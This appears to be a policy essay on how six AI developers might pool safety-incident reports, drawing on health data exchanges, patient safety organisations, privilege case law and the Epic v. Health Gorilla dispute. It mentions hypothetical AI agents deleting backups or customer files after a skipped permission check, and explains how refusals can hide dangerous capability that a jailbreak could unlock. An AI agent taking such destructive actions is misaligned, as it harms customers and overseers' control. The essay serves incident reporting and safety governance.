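The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. Suppose that, out of 100 factual questions, model X answers 30 and gets 12 wrong, while model Y answers 90 and gets 40 wrong. X makes less than a third as many errors per question asked. But the models' error rates are similar when they answer, at 40 percent for X and 44 percent for Y, and Y gives 50 correct answers while X gives only 18. Each developer could report accurate numbers and still choose the measure that favours its own model.

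The most serious mistake is to confuse a model that can't do something dangerous with one that refuses to. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. The first test, on a version that never refuses, estimates the harm an attacker could do by getting around the safeguards or stealing the model. The second, on a version with its trained refusals and filters in place, estimates the harm an attacker could do through the ordinary product.

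For example, a model that could complete 80 percent of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses half of them at random will score 40 percent. A weaker model that can complete only 40 percent but never refuses gets the same score. The first model is much more dangerous if somebody finds a jailbreak, but a developer that received only the two scores could not tell the models apart.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025, few developers reported both results. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only the results after safeguards. Anthropic tested whether a "low-refusal" version of its models would help with weapons, but didn't say how often that version refused. Meta described one set of tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Practices may have changed since, but the survey shows how easily two developers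 can use similar words for different tests.

Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make, because a test can show only what they got the model to do. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. Better prompts or tools can raise the score further. A developer that makes little effort will therefore report results that make its model look safer, even if it doesn't intend to.

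### What a common format would have to record

To compare results from different developers, a reader would need at least the following details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | A newer version may behave differently |
| Safeguards that were on, and the share of requests refused | A low score may reflect refusals rather than inability |
| Tools, web access and reasoning settings | They can raise or lower a score |
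| Number of attempts, and how the score combines them | One success in 50 attempts differs from one in one |
| Effort to draw out abilities, such as staff hours, prompts tried and extra training | Weak effort makes a model look safer |
| Version of the test, and the models its designers tried it on | Attacks designed for one model may fail on another |
| Grading method and its measured error rate | Grading mistakes can change a ranking |
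| Who ran the test | Developers know their own models best |

Many of these details are also commercially sensitive. Bowen and colleagues suggest that when security prevents full publication, developers should give the details to a government body and publish at least whether the model crossed a set threshold. The six developers could share results in a similar way. A trusted tester would check the details, and the other members would see only "above" or "below". This would reveal less than a score, but in a group of six, a rival could still learn who was ahead.

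A common format would also be less useful for test results than it is for Sentinel. An insurer can convert a ten-year-old prescription into the shared format because the patient got the same drug however the insurer recorded it. But a test score depends on how the developer ran the test. If B gave its model web access and C didn't, A could learn from a record of the difference not to compare the scores, but no conversion could make them comparable. The developers would have to agree on the settings before testing, or one of them would have to rerun the test.

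## Who holds the data and who answers for it

When an Indianapolis hospital sends a blood test result to the central repository of the state's health information exchange, both organisations hold the result and have legal duties to protect it. Under HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, the hospital is a "covered entity" and stays responsible for its own records. The exchange is its "business associate", a contractor that handles patient data on the hospital's behalf.

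The hospital and the exchange sign a business associate agreement, which limits what the exchange may do with the data. The exchange must keep the data secure and hold its own subcontractors to the same terms. After a breach, it must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The hospital must then tell the patients, though it can delegate this. Federal regulators can also fine the exchange directly. Rules from the State of Rhode Island (2025) make the agreement a condition of contributing, because they define a "data-submitting partner" as one that has signed the agreement with the exchange.

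A separate participation agreement usually sets out how the exchange runs, including what data each member sends, what fees it pays and how much notice it must give before leaving.

No equivalent of HIPAA covers near-miss reports. Privacy laws protect the users quoted in the reports, but the six AI developers would have to write most other duties into a contract. Suppose the pool's operator loses a file in which B's customers describe their illnesses. The customers gave their messages to B, so they will blame B. B would want the contract to require the operator to warn it at once, help it contact the customers and pay for the damage.

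### One contract instead of fifteen

If each pair of members signs its own contract, *n* members need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contracts. Six developers would need 15, and 100 hospitals would need 4,950. Pairs could also agree on different terms, so a hospital would have to check which contract applied before answering a query.

American health networks replaced these with one contract that everybody signs. According to eHealth Exchange's *Data Use and Reciprocal Support Agreement* (2019), a team drafted the agreement in 2008, during trials of a national network under federal leadership. Federal agencies and other organisations began signing it in November 2009. Members must also sign a participation agreement with the network's operator (eHealth Exchange, 2019). If six developers copied this arrangement, they would need one shared contract and six participation agreements, seven in total.

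The shared contract deals with several questions that Santa Barbara's lawyers never settled:

| Question | Answer in the Data Use and Reciprocal Support Agreement | What AI developers would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Must members reply? | A member that requests records for treatment must answer such requests too, even if only to say it can't supply the data | A deadline, and separate replies for "no match" and "we didn't search" |
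| Who vouches for the data? | The sender promises a faithful copy of its records, not that they are medically correct | A warning to test any suggested fix before relying on it |
| Who is liable? | Each member answers for its own acts and omissions | Who pays if a leak from one member helps attackers break another's safeguards |
| Who hears about a breach? | The governing committee and the members it is likely to affect | An immediate warning if the lost file contains working attack prompts |

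Approved networks sign TEFCA's Common Agreement with the coordinating body, and each network then passes a standard set of terms down to its hospitals and clinics, so all of them can follow the same rules without signing the same document. The agreement also extends most of HIPAA's privacy and security requirements to members that HIPAA doesn't cover. AI developers could likewise take on duties by contract before any law imposed them.

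A shared contract needs a way to deal with members who break it. Under eHealth Exchange's policy (2023), a member can suspend itself, and the network's coordinating committee can suspend a member for cause. Once the member completes a corrective plan, the committee tells staff to restore any digital credentials it had lost and to notify the other members. TEFCA's coordinating body can also suspend a network.

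Suspension stops new requests, but it doesn't retrieve data the member already has. In March 2026 a federal judge permanently barred GuardDog from requesting records through TEFCA or Carequality and ordered it to delete patient data it had obtained through them. *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog* (2026) is an account of the order by Epic, a party to the case. AI developers would have even more trouble enforcing such an order, because engineers who have read a rival's report will remember how the rival's safeguard failed even after their company deletes the report.

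A single contract requires every developer to accept the same terms. A may trust B with details that it would never show D, but the most cautious of the six legal departments will tend to limit what all of them share. The developers could instead sign a basic contract with optional schedules, although every schedule that only some of them signed would bring back part of the original problem.

### When a member leaves

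HIPAA requires a business associate agreement to make the contractor return or destroy the patient data when the agreement ends, if that is feasible. If it isn't, the contractor must keep protecting the data and can use them only for the purposes that prevent their return or destruction.

These terms cover the exchange's own copy. A hospital that fetched an outside record and used it to treat someone will normally keep it in that patient's chart, even if the hospital that supplied it has left the network. How much a departing AI developer could take back would depend on the design:

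| Design | What the departing developer can withdraw | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Central repository | Its reports, if the contract makes the operator delete them | Backups, for a time, and the conclusions staff drew from the reports |
| Federated query | Its future answers | Copies that other members fetched earlier |
| Hybrid | Its index entries and future answers | Copies that other members fetched earlier |
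| Distributed analysis | Its future answers | Totals already published, and any model trained with its data |

Full deletion would protect the departing developer but could damage the pool. If the operator had announced a fault because A, C and D each reported it, deleting D's report would leave the others with a warning that nobody could check. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the original reports and keep short summaries without names or internal details. D would have to agree to this when it joined, because it would have little reason to agree when it left.

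If A buys D, it acquires D's reports and perhaps D's rights in the pool, so the contract should count the combined company as one developer from then on. Suppose the pool announces a fault only after three developers have reported it. If A and D still counted separately, their reports and one from another developer would be enough, and A would know that the third report came from one of only four companies.

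### When the exchange closes

The MetroChicago exchange, which held records on more than two million patients, nearly lost its data in 2016 because of its hosting company, Sandlot Solutions. A local hospital council ran the exchange, but the data sat on Sandlot's servers. According to HIPAA Journal, Sandlot told the council on 28 March that it was going out of business, and allegedly cut off access a day later. It planned to hand over a copy of the raw data on 8 April and delete everything on its own servers within 24 hours.

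The council sued on 5 April. It argued that any fault in the transfer could force the exchange to close, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What if your business associate went out of business suddenly*. Deleting the data would also have destroyed the logs showing when someone had opened a patient's file. A federal judge barred Sandlot from destroying the data for at least 14 days, JD Supra reports.

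Sandlot's offer of the raw data would have satisfied a promise that covered only the return of all data. But an exchange also depends on the links between patients' records, the translations of local codes and the access logs. An AI pool would likewise need its links between reports of the same fault, and rebuilding those takes far longer than copying the reports. The operator could restore the whole system somewhere else once a year to check, before any crisis, that nothing it needs is missing.

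Idaho's central health data exchange ran out of money while it still held patients' records. Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Health Data Exchange files for bankruptcy* (2022) reports debts of $4 million and three lawsuits. Chapter 11 bankruptcy let the exchange keep operating. The exchange said the records belonged to patients and providers, but National Law Review noted that deciding what to do with the database after a closure would be a huge job. The exchange left bankruptcy in 2023 with a plan to pay a quarter of its debts. A year later the state ended its contract with the exchange, citing concerns about accounting, data security and a lack of transparency, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2024).

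Even a planned change of operator can interrupt the service. Iowa law requires the state to hold a competition at least every eight years to choose who runs its exchange. Converge Health Iowa won the 2025 competition and replaced CyncHealth, which also runs Nebraska's exchange, according to Healthcare Innovation's *State of Iowa Replaces Statewide HIE Operator* (2026). In February, the state's health department was still negotiating the start with the new operator and the handover with the old one (Iowa HHS, 2026). Converge Health Iowa then described its first task as restoring connections and access to data, which suggests that some members had lost them. The state would have had more leverage if it had agreed the handover terms years earlier, when CyncHealth still wanted the contract.

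Exchanges often close more quietly than this. eHealth Exchange's *Prior Production Participants* lists several that stopped operating between 2015 and 2018, and others that have exchanged data through a larger neighbouring exchange since 2021. Some authorities now plan for closures. The DC Department of Health Care Finance's *Policy Guidance on Notice of Cease of Operations by Registered Entities* (2023) gives guidelines for exchanges that intend to close.

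### Patient Safety Organizations

Hospitals have a separate channel for reporting what went wrong, and it is closer to what AI developers need than an exchange of patient records. Congress created it in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, following a well-known report on medical errors, *To Err Is Human*. Lawmakers wanted hospitals to discuss mistakes openly without giving evidence to people who might sue them. A report moves through the system in four steps:

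1. A hospital collects and analyses reports of errors and near misses in an internal "patient safety evaluation system".
2. It sends some of this material to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO) of its choice.
3. The PSO looks for causes and patterns across its members and advises them.
4. The PSO may forward reports to a federal contractor, which removes identifying details before they enter a national database, the Network of Patient Safety Databases.

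All four steps are voluntary. PSOs can be private or public bodies, but health insurers and regulators can't run them. They get no federal money for the work, and each must have contracts with at least two providers. AHRQ, a federal health research agency, lists the PSOs and oversees the programme, but neither it nor the rest of the health department can see who submitted a report to the national database. Reports are therefore stored centrally at two levels, first by the PSO, which knows where each report came from and can ask questions, and then in the national database, which holds only anonymous versions.

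#### Privilege and confidentiality

The law calls the protected material "patient safety work product". It includes reports and analyses that a provider prepares for a PSO and sends to it, the PSO's own analyses, and the deliberations inside the hospital's evaluation system. The U.S. Code protects this material in two ways.

*Privilege* prevents courts and agencies from subpoenaing the material and prevents anyone from using it as evidence in a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing. It also exempts the material from freedom-of-information requests. *Confidentiality* limits what the people who hold the material can disclose. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable report faces a statutory fine of up to $10,000 for each act.

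Both protections have exceptions. A judge can release material for a criminal case after privately confirming that it contains evidence of a crime and that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Providers can share a report if everyone it identifies agrees. A document usually stays protected after it is shared, so a hospital doesn't lose the privilege by sending its analysis to a PSO. The law also bars hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith.

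The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills or other original records. A hospital also can't protect an existing document by sending a copy to a PSO.

#### Take-up and usefulness

The health department's inspector general surveyed a random sample of hospitals in 2018, and 474 replied. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) estimates that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO). Of the hospitals that did, 97 percent found it valuable, and 80 percent said its feedback had helped prevent further incidents. One hospital identified and fixed a faulty medical device after its PSO warned members about it. These ratings are the opinions of hospitals that had chosen to take part, so they don't measure how much harm the programme prevented.

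Some of the benefit came from "safe tables", meetings PSOs hold where members discuss errors under the law's protection. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them, and that providers who hesitated to submit written reports would still talk.

The national database has done much worse. The contractor that removes identifying details was ready to receive data in 2012, but the database's public website didn't open until June 2019, partly because removing the details also removed much of the data's value. By then 18 PSOs had contributed, and three of them had supplied 87 percent of the records. HHS OIG's follow-up, *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), found that only three PSOs contributed in 2022. They sent 200,110 reports, while one PSO told the inspectors it collected 500,000 a year.

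One reason was the reporting format. The national database accepts only data in AHRQ's "Common Formats", and in 2018, 42 percent of PSOs neither used these formats nor converted their data to them. The formats also fit some events poorly. One PSO said that as many as 80 percent of its events ended up in the category "other", which would make a national count nearly useless. When the inspectors interviewed five PSOs in 2025, four had modified the formats and the fifth didn't use them.

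PSOs also had little reason to contribute. They paid for the translation and mostly got back trends too general to help a hospital. Some hospitals didn't trust the database because they feared the government would use their reports to punish them.

Even a perfect database would have missed most of the harm. In another study, the inspector general found that hospitals' reporting systems failed to record 49 percent of the harm to patients. If 59 percent of hospitals use a PSO, and those hospitals record 51 percent of their harmful events, PSOs can learn of at most about 30 percent of all such events, assuming that participating hospitals are typical.

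HHS OIG suggested distributed analysis, in which queries go to the PSOs or hospitals and only the results are collected. That would ease fears about handing over individual reports, and software might be able to read data in different formats. The results would be more useful only if somebody asked better questions. AHRQ accepted all four of HHS OIG's recommendations. By March 2026, HHS OIG had marked two as complete, including the one on clearer information about security and data use, but the recommendation to use new technology was still open.

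### How courts have limited the privilege

In May 2022 a patient, Marietta Jones, fell on the way to the bathroom in a Kentucky hospital and fractured her hip. Her illness had left her in an altered mental state, so she couldn't remember the fall, and the trial judge found that her medical record didn't show where or how it happened. She sued and asked for the hospital's reports. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from the day of the fall and a 40-page analysis of its causes.

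In *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court let Jones have the hospital's incident report but not its analysis. State rules required hospitals to track incidents, so the privilege didn't cover the report, even though the hospital said it had also sent it to a patient safety organization (PSO). The hospital had prepared the analysis for the PSO, so the privilege covered all of it, including the plain facts about the fall. The court noted that Jones could still seek those facts by questioning witnesses and requesting other documents.

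Other courts have disagreed about where to draw this line. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of "adverse medical incidents", including incidents that harmed other patients. The Florida Supreme Court considered whether the federal privilege overrode that right in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (2017, on Justia), and held that the records at issue fell outside the privilege. A PSO later told HHS OIG that some Florida hospitals had held back from reporting because they weren't sure what the law protected.

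A federal appeals court took a broader view of the privilege in a case involving a Florida hospital group and a surgeon it had dismissed after surgical errors. The surgeon alleged discrimination and sought the files on colleagues who had made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered the hospital group to produce the files because it also used them for other purposes, such as internal reviews of doctors. The Eleventh Circuit's *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* (2024) rejected that reasoning, holding that a document can have more than one purpose and still be protected. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024) reports that the trial judge then reconsidered and kept the files private.

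The hospital group had prepared well for this argument by keeping its safety analyses in one database and writing its mandatory state reports in another system. The Kentucky hospital lost the dispute over its incident report because its own rules, under state regulation, required that report. Keeping two sets of files is tedious, but it seems the most reliable way to preserve the privilege.

Hospitals also have to prove that they followed the procedure. In July 2025 a Pennsylvania court upheld the privilege for documents that a hospital had produced within its evaluation system and reported to a PSO, according to National Law Review. In 2026 a New York appeals court ordered disclosure because a provider hadn't shown that a PSO received and reviewed its reports. Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) points out that the statute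 doesn't require this for internal deliberations, which were the basis of the provider's claim. So a hospital writing a report today can't be sure whether a court will protect it. In the inspector general's 2018 survey, nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that had stayed out of the programme cited uncertainty about legal protection as a factor.

### What protects a candid AI report

AI developers have no law like this one. If developer A writes that its agent deleted backups because engineers skipped a permission check, a customer who loses data the next month can demand the document in a lawsuit. Hoefer notes that regulators and prosecutors could also use such a report.

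American courts generally shield confidential legal advice and material prepared for a lawsuit, so an AI developer's lawyers can already protect some investigations. But a developer that shows such a document to a competitor can lose the protection, which often gives it a reason to keep its best analysis to itself. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 reverses this incentive for hospitals, which gain protection by sending their analysis to a patient safety organization (PSO).

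The report could also start a legal deadline, a risk the Frontier Model Forum has warned about. If A's engineers conclude while writing the report that the event was a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, A has 15 days to notify the state. Developers could write the contract so that sharing a report isn't by itself an admission that the event met a legal threshold, but the contract couldn't cancel a duty the event had already triggered.

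Receiving a report carries a risk too. If A warns the others about the missing permission check, and B does nothing and its agent later deletes a customer's files, the warning is evidence against B because it shows that B knew about the danger. A law that protected only contributors would therefore give members a reason not to read the reports they receive.

The current and proposed AI schemes offer much less protection than the patient safety law:

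| Scheme | Confidentiality | Privilege in civil lawsuits | Safe harbour from penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's copy is exempt from public-records requests | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No | No |
| SAFE draft | The first report is confidential, but a public account normally follows within 30 days | No | No |
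| 2005 patient safety act | Covers identifiable reports, with exceptions | Yes, for patient safety work product | No, but disciplinary bodies can't use the protected material |

SB 53's exemption keeps journalists from getting a report from the state's files, but an injured person can still demand the developer's own copy in court. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will give claimants a stronger way to get evidence. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, but they must still protect trade secrets.

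Another weakness of SAFE is that its confidentiality would rest on a private agreement, which can't override a subpoena. According to Axios, its draft also invites government agencies as "non-controlling observers". That could help officials learn about new failures, but hospitals' distrust of the national database suggests that some companies would write their reports more cautiously with a regulator present. If the pool held everyone's reports, a lawyer could also send one subpoena to the operator instead of one to each of the six developers. The patient safety act partly prevents this in health care by limiting when a court can make a PSO produce information that is available elsewhere, even if that information is unprotected. The developers' contract could at least require the operator to warn contributors about a subpoena in time for them to object.

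A *safe harbour* would promise lower penalties, or none, to a company that reported early and honestly. Unlike a privilege, it would not keep the report out of a customer's lawsuit. The safe harbours that GovAI proposes trying would therefore ease developers' worries about regulators more than their worries about lawsuits.

Applied to AI, the hospitals' rule would divide A's files roughly as follows:

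| A's document | Closest hospital document | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of what the agent did | Medical record | No |
| Report that SB 53 requires | Incident report that state rules require | No |
| Analysis of causes, written for the pool | Root cause analysis written for a PSO | Yes |
| The pool's comparison of several developers' cases | The PSO's own analysis | Yes |

This division would become less useful to developers if governments required more analysis. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 calls for developers to analyse root causes and write after-action reports. If it became compulsory, a court that followed Kentucky's reasoning could treat those documents as ordinary mandatory records. A developer would then need a second analysis for the pool, and its engineers would probably put their more candid remarks in that one.

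*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine industries and finds that few systems try to support both learning and accountability. A company is less likely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine it. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals could require separate systems. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum or SAFE could act like a patient safety organization, while mandatory reports went separately to regulators. Both bodies could also send anonymous summaries to a shared database, but the hospitals' experience gives little reason to expect they would do so without a clear benefit.

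### The case against protection

A privilege would disadvantage people who have suffered harm. Jones needed to know how she fell, and the hospital had a 40-page analysis that she couldn't read. The dismissed surgeon couldn't use the files she had requested to compare her case with her colleagues'. A patient safety group told HHS OIG that hospitals may be sending events to PSOs to hide them from patients and families. The inspectors didn't verify this, and a hospital's motive would be hard to prove, but the law makes such behaviour possible.

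Supporters of the privilege reply that, without it, the hospital might never have written the analysis, so Jones lost nothing she would otherwise have had. This is probably true of some documents. In the 2018 survey, 83 percent of participating hospitals called the legal protections a very important reason for working with a PSO. But hospitals also investigate serious accidents for other reasons, including to avoid repeating them, and nobody knows how many protected analyses hospitals would have written anyway.

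The public also got less than Congress intended. Individual hospitals seem to have learned from their PSOs, but the national database received very little data. The inspector general found that 27 percent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25 percent in 2018. These figures make it hard to argue that secrecy has led to a large national improvement. They don't prove that the programme failed, since many other things affect the rate and it might have been higher without PSOs.

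Patients have had almost no part in the system. Most of the PSOs the inspectors interviewed don't accept reports from patients, partly because they aren't sure the privilege would cover those reports. If an AI company's agent deleted a customer's files, a pool with the same rule would accept a report from the company but not from the customer.

Secrecy could do more damage in AI than in medicine. The Kentucky court could tell Jones to question the staff, because a caregiver was with her when she fell. When an AI agent deletes a company's files overnight, there may be no human witness, and the developer may hold the only detailed logs. Patients also have a legal right to see their medical records, while someone harmed by an AI agent may have no comparable right to see its logs before suing.

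A narrower privilege, covering only the analysis a developer wrote for the pool, could meet part of this objection. The developer would have to keep the underlying logs and hand them over to anyone with a plausible claim. If it had deleted them, the privilege would lapse, because the analysis might then be the only remaining account of what the agent did.

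## Who may see the data, and for what purpose

The privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital send a patient's records to another provider that is treating her without asking her first. States and exchanges can set stricter rules, so American exchanges have used three approaches to consent:

- **No consent required:** providers share records for treatment whenever the law allows it.
- **Opt-out:** the exchange shares a patient's records unless she objects. Maine's exchange does this with general medical data.
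- **Opt-in:** the exchange shares them only after she agrees.

Whether patients must opt in or opt out makes a large difference to how many records doctors can see. Before Vermont switched from opt-in to opt-out in March 2020, fewer than half of patients had agreed to let doctors open their records through the exchange. Only a few percent have refused since the switch.

This doesn't mean that half of Vermont had objected before, because people rarely give consent if nobody asks them for it. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and 950 would agree to share their records if asked. Under opt-in, busy staff ask only 400 of the 1,000, and 380 say yes. Other doctors then can't see the records of 570 people who would have agreed. Under opt-out, 20 of the 50 objectors fill in the form, and the exchange shares the records of the other 30 against their wishes. With these invented numbers, opt-out is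 better unless one wrongly shared record is worse than 19 missing ones.

Some health records can face stricter sharing rules. Federal rules generally require written consent before an addiction treatment programme can disclose a patient's records, even to another doctor, with exceptions for emergencies. HIPAA requires separate permission for most uses of a therapist's private notes, and many states have their own rules for mental health records or HIV tests.

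It is hard to separate such records from the rest with software. An exchange can withhold everything an addiction clinic wrote, but if the patient's medication list includes buprenorphine, a common treatment for opioid addiction, any doctor who sees the list can guess the diagnosis. Hiding the prescription too would protect her privacy, but another doctor might then prescribe a drug that is dangerous to take with it.

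### Six steps from admission to audit

An exchange also has to control who can ask for a record. In a federated network such as TEFCA, the national framework, this takes six steps:

| Step | What happens | What the hospital holding the record relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Vet the organisation | The network that sponsors it checks its evidence and lists it in a directory | Documents, and some of the applicant's own statements |
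| Identify the user | The organisation logs in its own staff | The requester's word |
| State a purpose | The requester's system attaches a code, such as the one for treatment | The requester's word |
| Release the record | The hospital's software answers automatically | The three steps above |
| Log the request | Computers record who asked, when, and the stated purpose | A true record of what may be a false statement |
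| Audit | Somebody looks for odd patterns and asks for proof of care | Mostly the requester's own files |

The first step has the most outside evidence. The Sequoia Project's *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026) sets out the vetting rules that applied in May. An applicant could submit evidence such as a listing in a federal Medicare directory, proof of a recent payment from an insurer, or a certificate of malpractice insurance. But on one route into the network, its own attestation was enough to show that its clinicians dealt with patients.

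Once an organisation is listed in the directory, hospitals tend to treat the listing as proof that it is trustworthy. Scott Stuewe of DirectTrust, an industry body, described this problem in a panel discussion reported in Health Data Management's *Data coordination at scale*. Networks delegate the enrolment of members to many companies, so the whole network is only as safe as the most careless of them. Networks also lack a reliable way to link a user to her employer and her role there.

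TEFCA allows six purposes, according to The Sequoia Project's *Frequently Asked Questions*: treatment, payment, health care operations, public health, decisions about government benefits, and patients' access to their own records. Treatment has two codes. Organisations *should* answer requests under the first, but providers *must* answer those under the second, without charge. The Sequoia Project (2026) points out that HIPAA defines treatment broadly and that a required response gives the requester "broad, automated access" to records.

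Nobody at the hospital reads the request before the software answers it. Human review would catch some false claims, but an emergency doctor can't wait for a clerk to approve her query.

Auditing is harder in a federated network than in a central repository, where one operator sees every query. If a company takes 17,000 records in a month from 200 hospitals, each hospital sends an average of 85, or fewer than three a day, and would have little reason to notice.

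### Epic v. Health Gorilla

A lawsuit filed on 13 January 2026 concerns requests of this kind. Epic, which makes health record software, sued together with three health systems and OCHIN, which supplies technology to clinics. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, which connects organisations to TEFCA and Carequality. Epic and Health Gorilla both run approved networks within TEFCA, so they are competitors.

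The plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla's customers took nearly 300,000 records from Epic's users by claiming to treat the patients, then marketed the records to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* lists shell companies, fictitious websites and sham provider numbers among the alleged methods. The customers also allegedly sent clinically useless documents back into the network to look like real clinics.

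One defendant, RavillaMed, offers care for chronic conditions. It allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's users in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, and sent back far fewer. Epic calls this imbalance a red flag because a real provider would normally create records of its own. The imbalance is a reasonable ground for an investigation, but a legitimate service that monitors many patients might also take many more records than it sends back.

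The complaint also alleges that companies returned under new names. According to HIPAA Journal, it alleges that after Carequality banned Integritort in October 2024, the company's former chief executive co-founded Mammoth, which began taking records through Health Gorilla.

Health Gorilla denies the allegations. It says it suspended the connections and opened an investigation as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, and that the lawsuit relies on facts it volunteered. It says the case is part of a pattern of Epic deterring competitors. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the networks' contracts require members to try a dispute process before suing. The contracts make an exception for urgent court orders to prevent irreparable harm, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms*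 (2026).

The clearest evidence so far concerns GuardDog, the company that a judge barred from both networks. GuardDog admitted, in a judgment it agreed to, that it had planned to care for patients but had instead spent its whole existence requesting and summarising records and giving them to law firms. It said it had thought this was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claimed to have told it, and the two statements could both be true.

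Days later, GuardDog's co-owner Justine Hanna said in a joint press release with Health Gorilla that the company's services had been for treatment after all, and that the patients had signed HIPAA authorisations. They may have, and a patient can authorise a hospital to send her records to a lawyer. But her signature doesn't turn the lawyer's request into treatment, and hospitals answered automatically because the requests were labelled as treatment. An exchange therefore has to check consent and purpose separately.

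In the same release, Health Gorilla said it had relied on GuardDog's statements in good faith as part of its standard process for admitting customers. If so, the step with the most outside evidence also depended heavily on the applicant's own statements.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| GuardDog obtained records under a treatment purpose and gave them to law firms | Admitted in a court judgment, though its co-owner later said the services were for treatment |
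| Other customers of Health Gorilla did the same | Alleged |
| Health Gorilla knew, or ignored clear signs | Alleged and denied |
| SelfRx took more than 100,000 records | Epic dropped its claims in June 2026 |
| Epic sued in order to suppress competition | Alleged by Health Gorilla |

Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) reports that the judgment against GuardDog leaves the claims against the other defendants open. The judgment came from a settlement, so no court tested the evidence at trial.

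The claim against SelfRx may be the most worrying for anyone designing a network. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records. If that is right, somebody made a huge number of requests in SelfRx's name, and the network's logs would have recorded them all as coming from SelfRx.

Patients have sued too. In August, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) assigned nine proposed class actions to one judge in southern Florida, and the panel said it intended to add Epic's case. The unresolved questions it listed include whether and when Health Gorilla knew of its customers' plans. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists Epic's case as pending.

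Some of the patients are also suing Epic and the hospitals that released their records. Patients may therefore sue a hospital that answers a false request, but if it questions too many requests, others may accuse it of *information blocking*, which means unlawfully obstructing the exchange of health data. Health Data Management's *Charges fly as Epic files legal complaint against Health Gorilla* reports that, according to Epic's complaint, Health Gorilla made this accusation when Epic and its customers began asking questions.

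### Should one body vet everyone?

Nine days after the lawsuit, 63 health care providers wrote to The Sequoia Project, TEFCA's coordinating body. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), they described a "clear pattern" of improper access and asked for central review of organisations seeking patient data, continuous monitoring and more openness about who exchanges what. MEDITECH's *Why trust is the foundation of national health data exchange* (2026) also called for central vetting instead of relying on applicants' own statements. But MEDITECH, which competes with Epic in health record software, wanted members to settle their concerns through the networks' own procedures and warned that public escalation undermines trust.

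The Sequoia Project had already been working on the treatment rules since September 2025. In February it proposed a "Know Your Participant" list of information that the approved networks would collect from every organisation they connect. Its *TEFCA Treatment Exchange Purpose Changes Under Consideration* (2026) says the list would cover everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the organisation, any earlier connection to TEFCA, and how that connection ended. These details are meant to identify companies that return under new names, but an excluded founder who came back as an employee, or with a 4 percent stake, might not appear among the owners.

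Providers would also have to show that an insurer had paid them within the past 30 days. The Sequoia Project would audit the lists, and it asked members whether to keep them in a central repository.

By May, the draft called for proof of a standard health care transaction, such as an insurance claim, within 90 days. Applicants whose requests didn't come from an ordinary record system would have to describe what triggers those requests. Commenters broadly supported objective evidence and more responsibility for the approved networks, but disagreed about adding central validation. The revised procedure, the Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Vetting Process* (2026), took effect on 3 August.

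The same reform was also meant to let more organisations demand records. Some providers covered by HIPAA had been unable to use the code that requires an answer, and the May draft would open it to all of them once they passed vetting. The draft would limit the code to a "documented present or planned clinical event", such as an appointment or a referral. But its examples also include a note in the patient's chart that somebody reviewed the records and acted on them, so a company could perhaps take a record first and document the event afterwards.

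Ryan Howells of Leavitt Partners, a consultancy, objected more generally at the panel on trust that any central body's ability to oversee the whole system is structurally limited. If a reviewer needed two hours for each of TEFCA's 100,000 or so organisations, reviewing them all once would take 200,000 hours, or the work of about 110 people for a year. A central body would probably have to check most applicants lightly and examine only the unusual ones closely.

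Automated monitoring is of limited help when misuse is rare, because most of the organisations it flags may be honest. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 organisations are misusing records, and the software flags 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 45 offenders and about 1,000 honest organisations, so roughly 96 percent of the flags would be false. Checking flagged organisations would still find offenders far more often than checking at random, but people would have to investigate every flag, and a small clinic could lose access to records while it waited.

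Requiring stricter evidence also has drawbacks. A newly opened clinic has no insurance claims to show, and a claim proves only that an organisation has treated somebody, not that it is treating the patient whose record it wants. Central vetting would make it harder for a fake clinic to join, but a real clinic that also sought records for profit could still pass.

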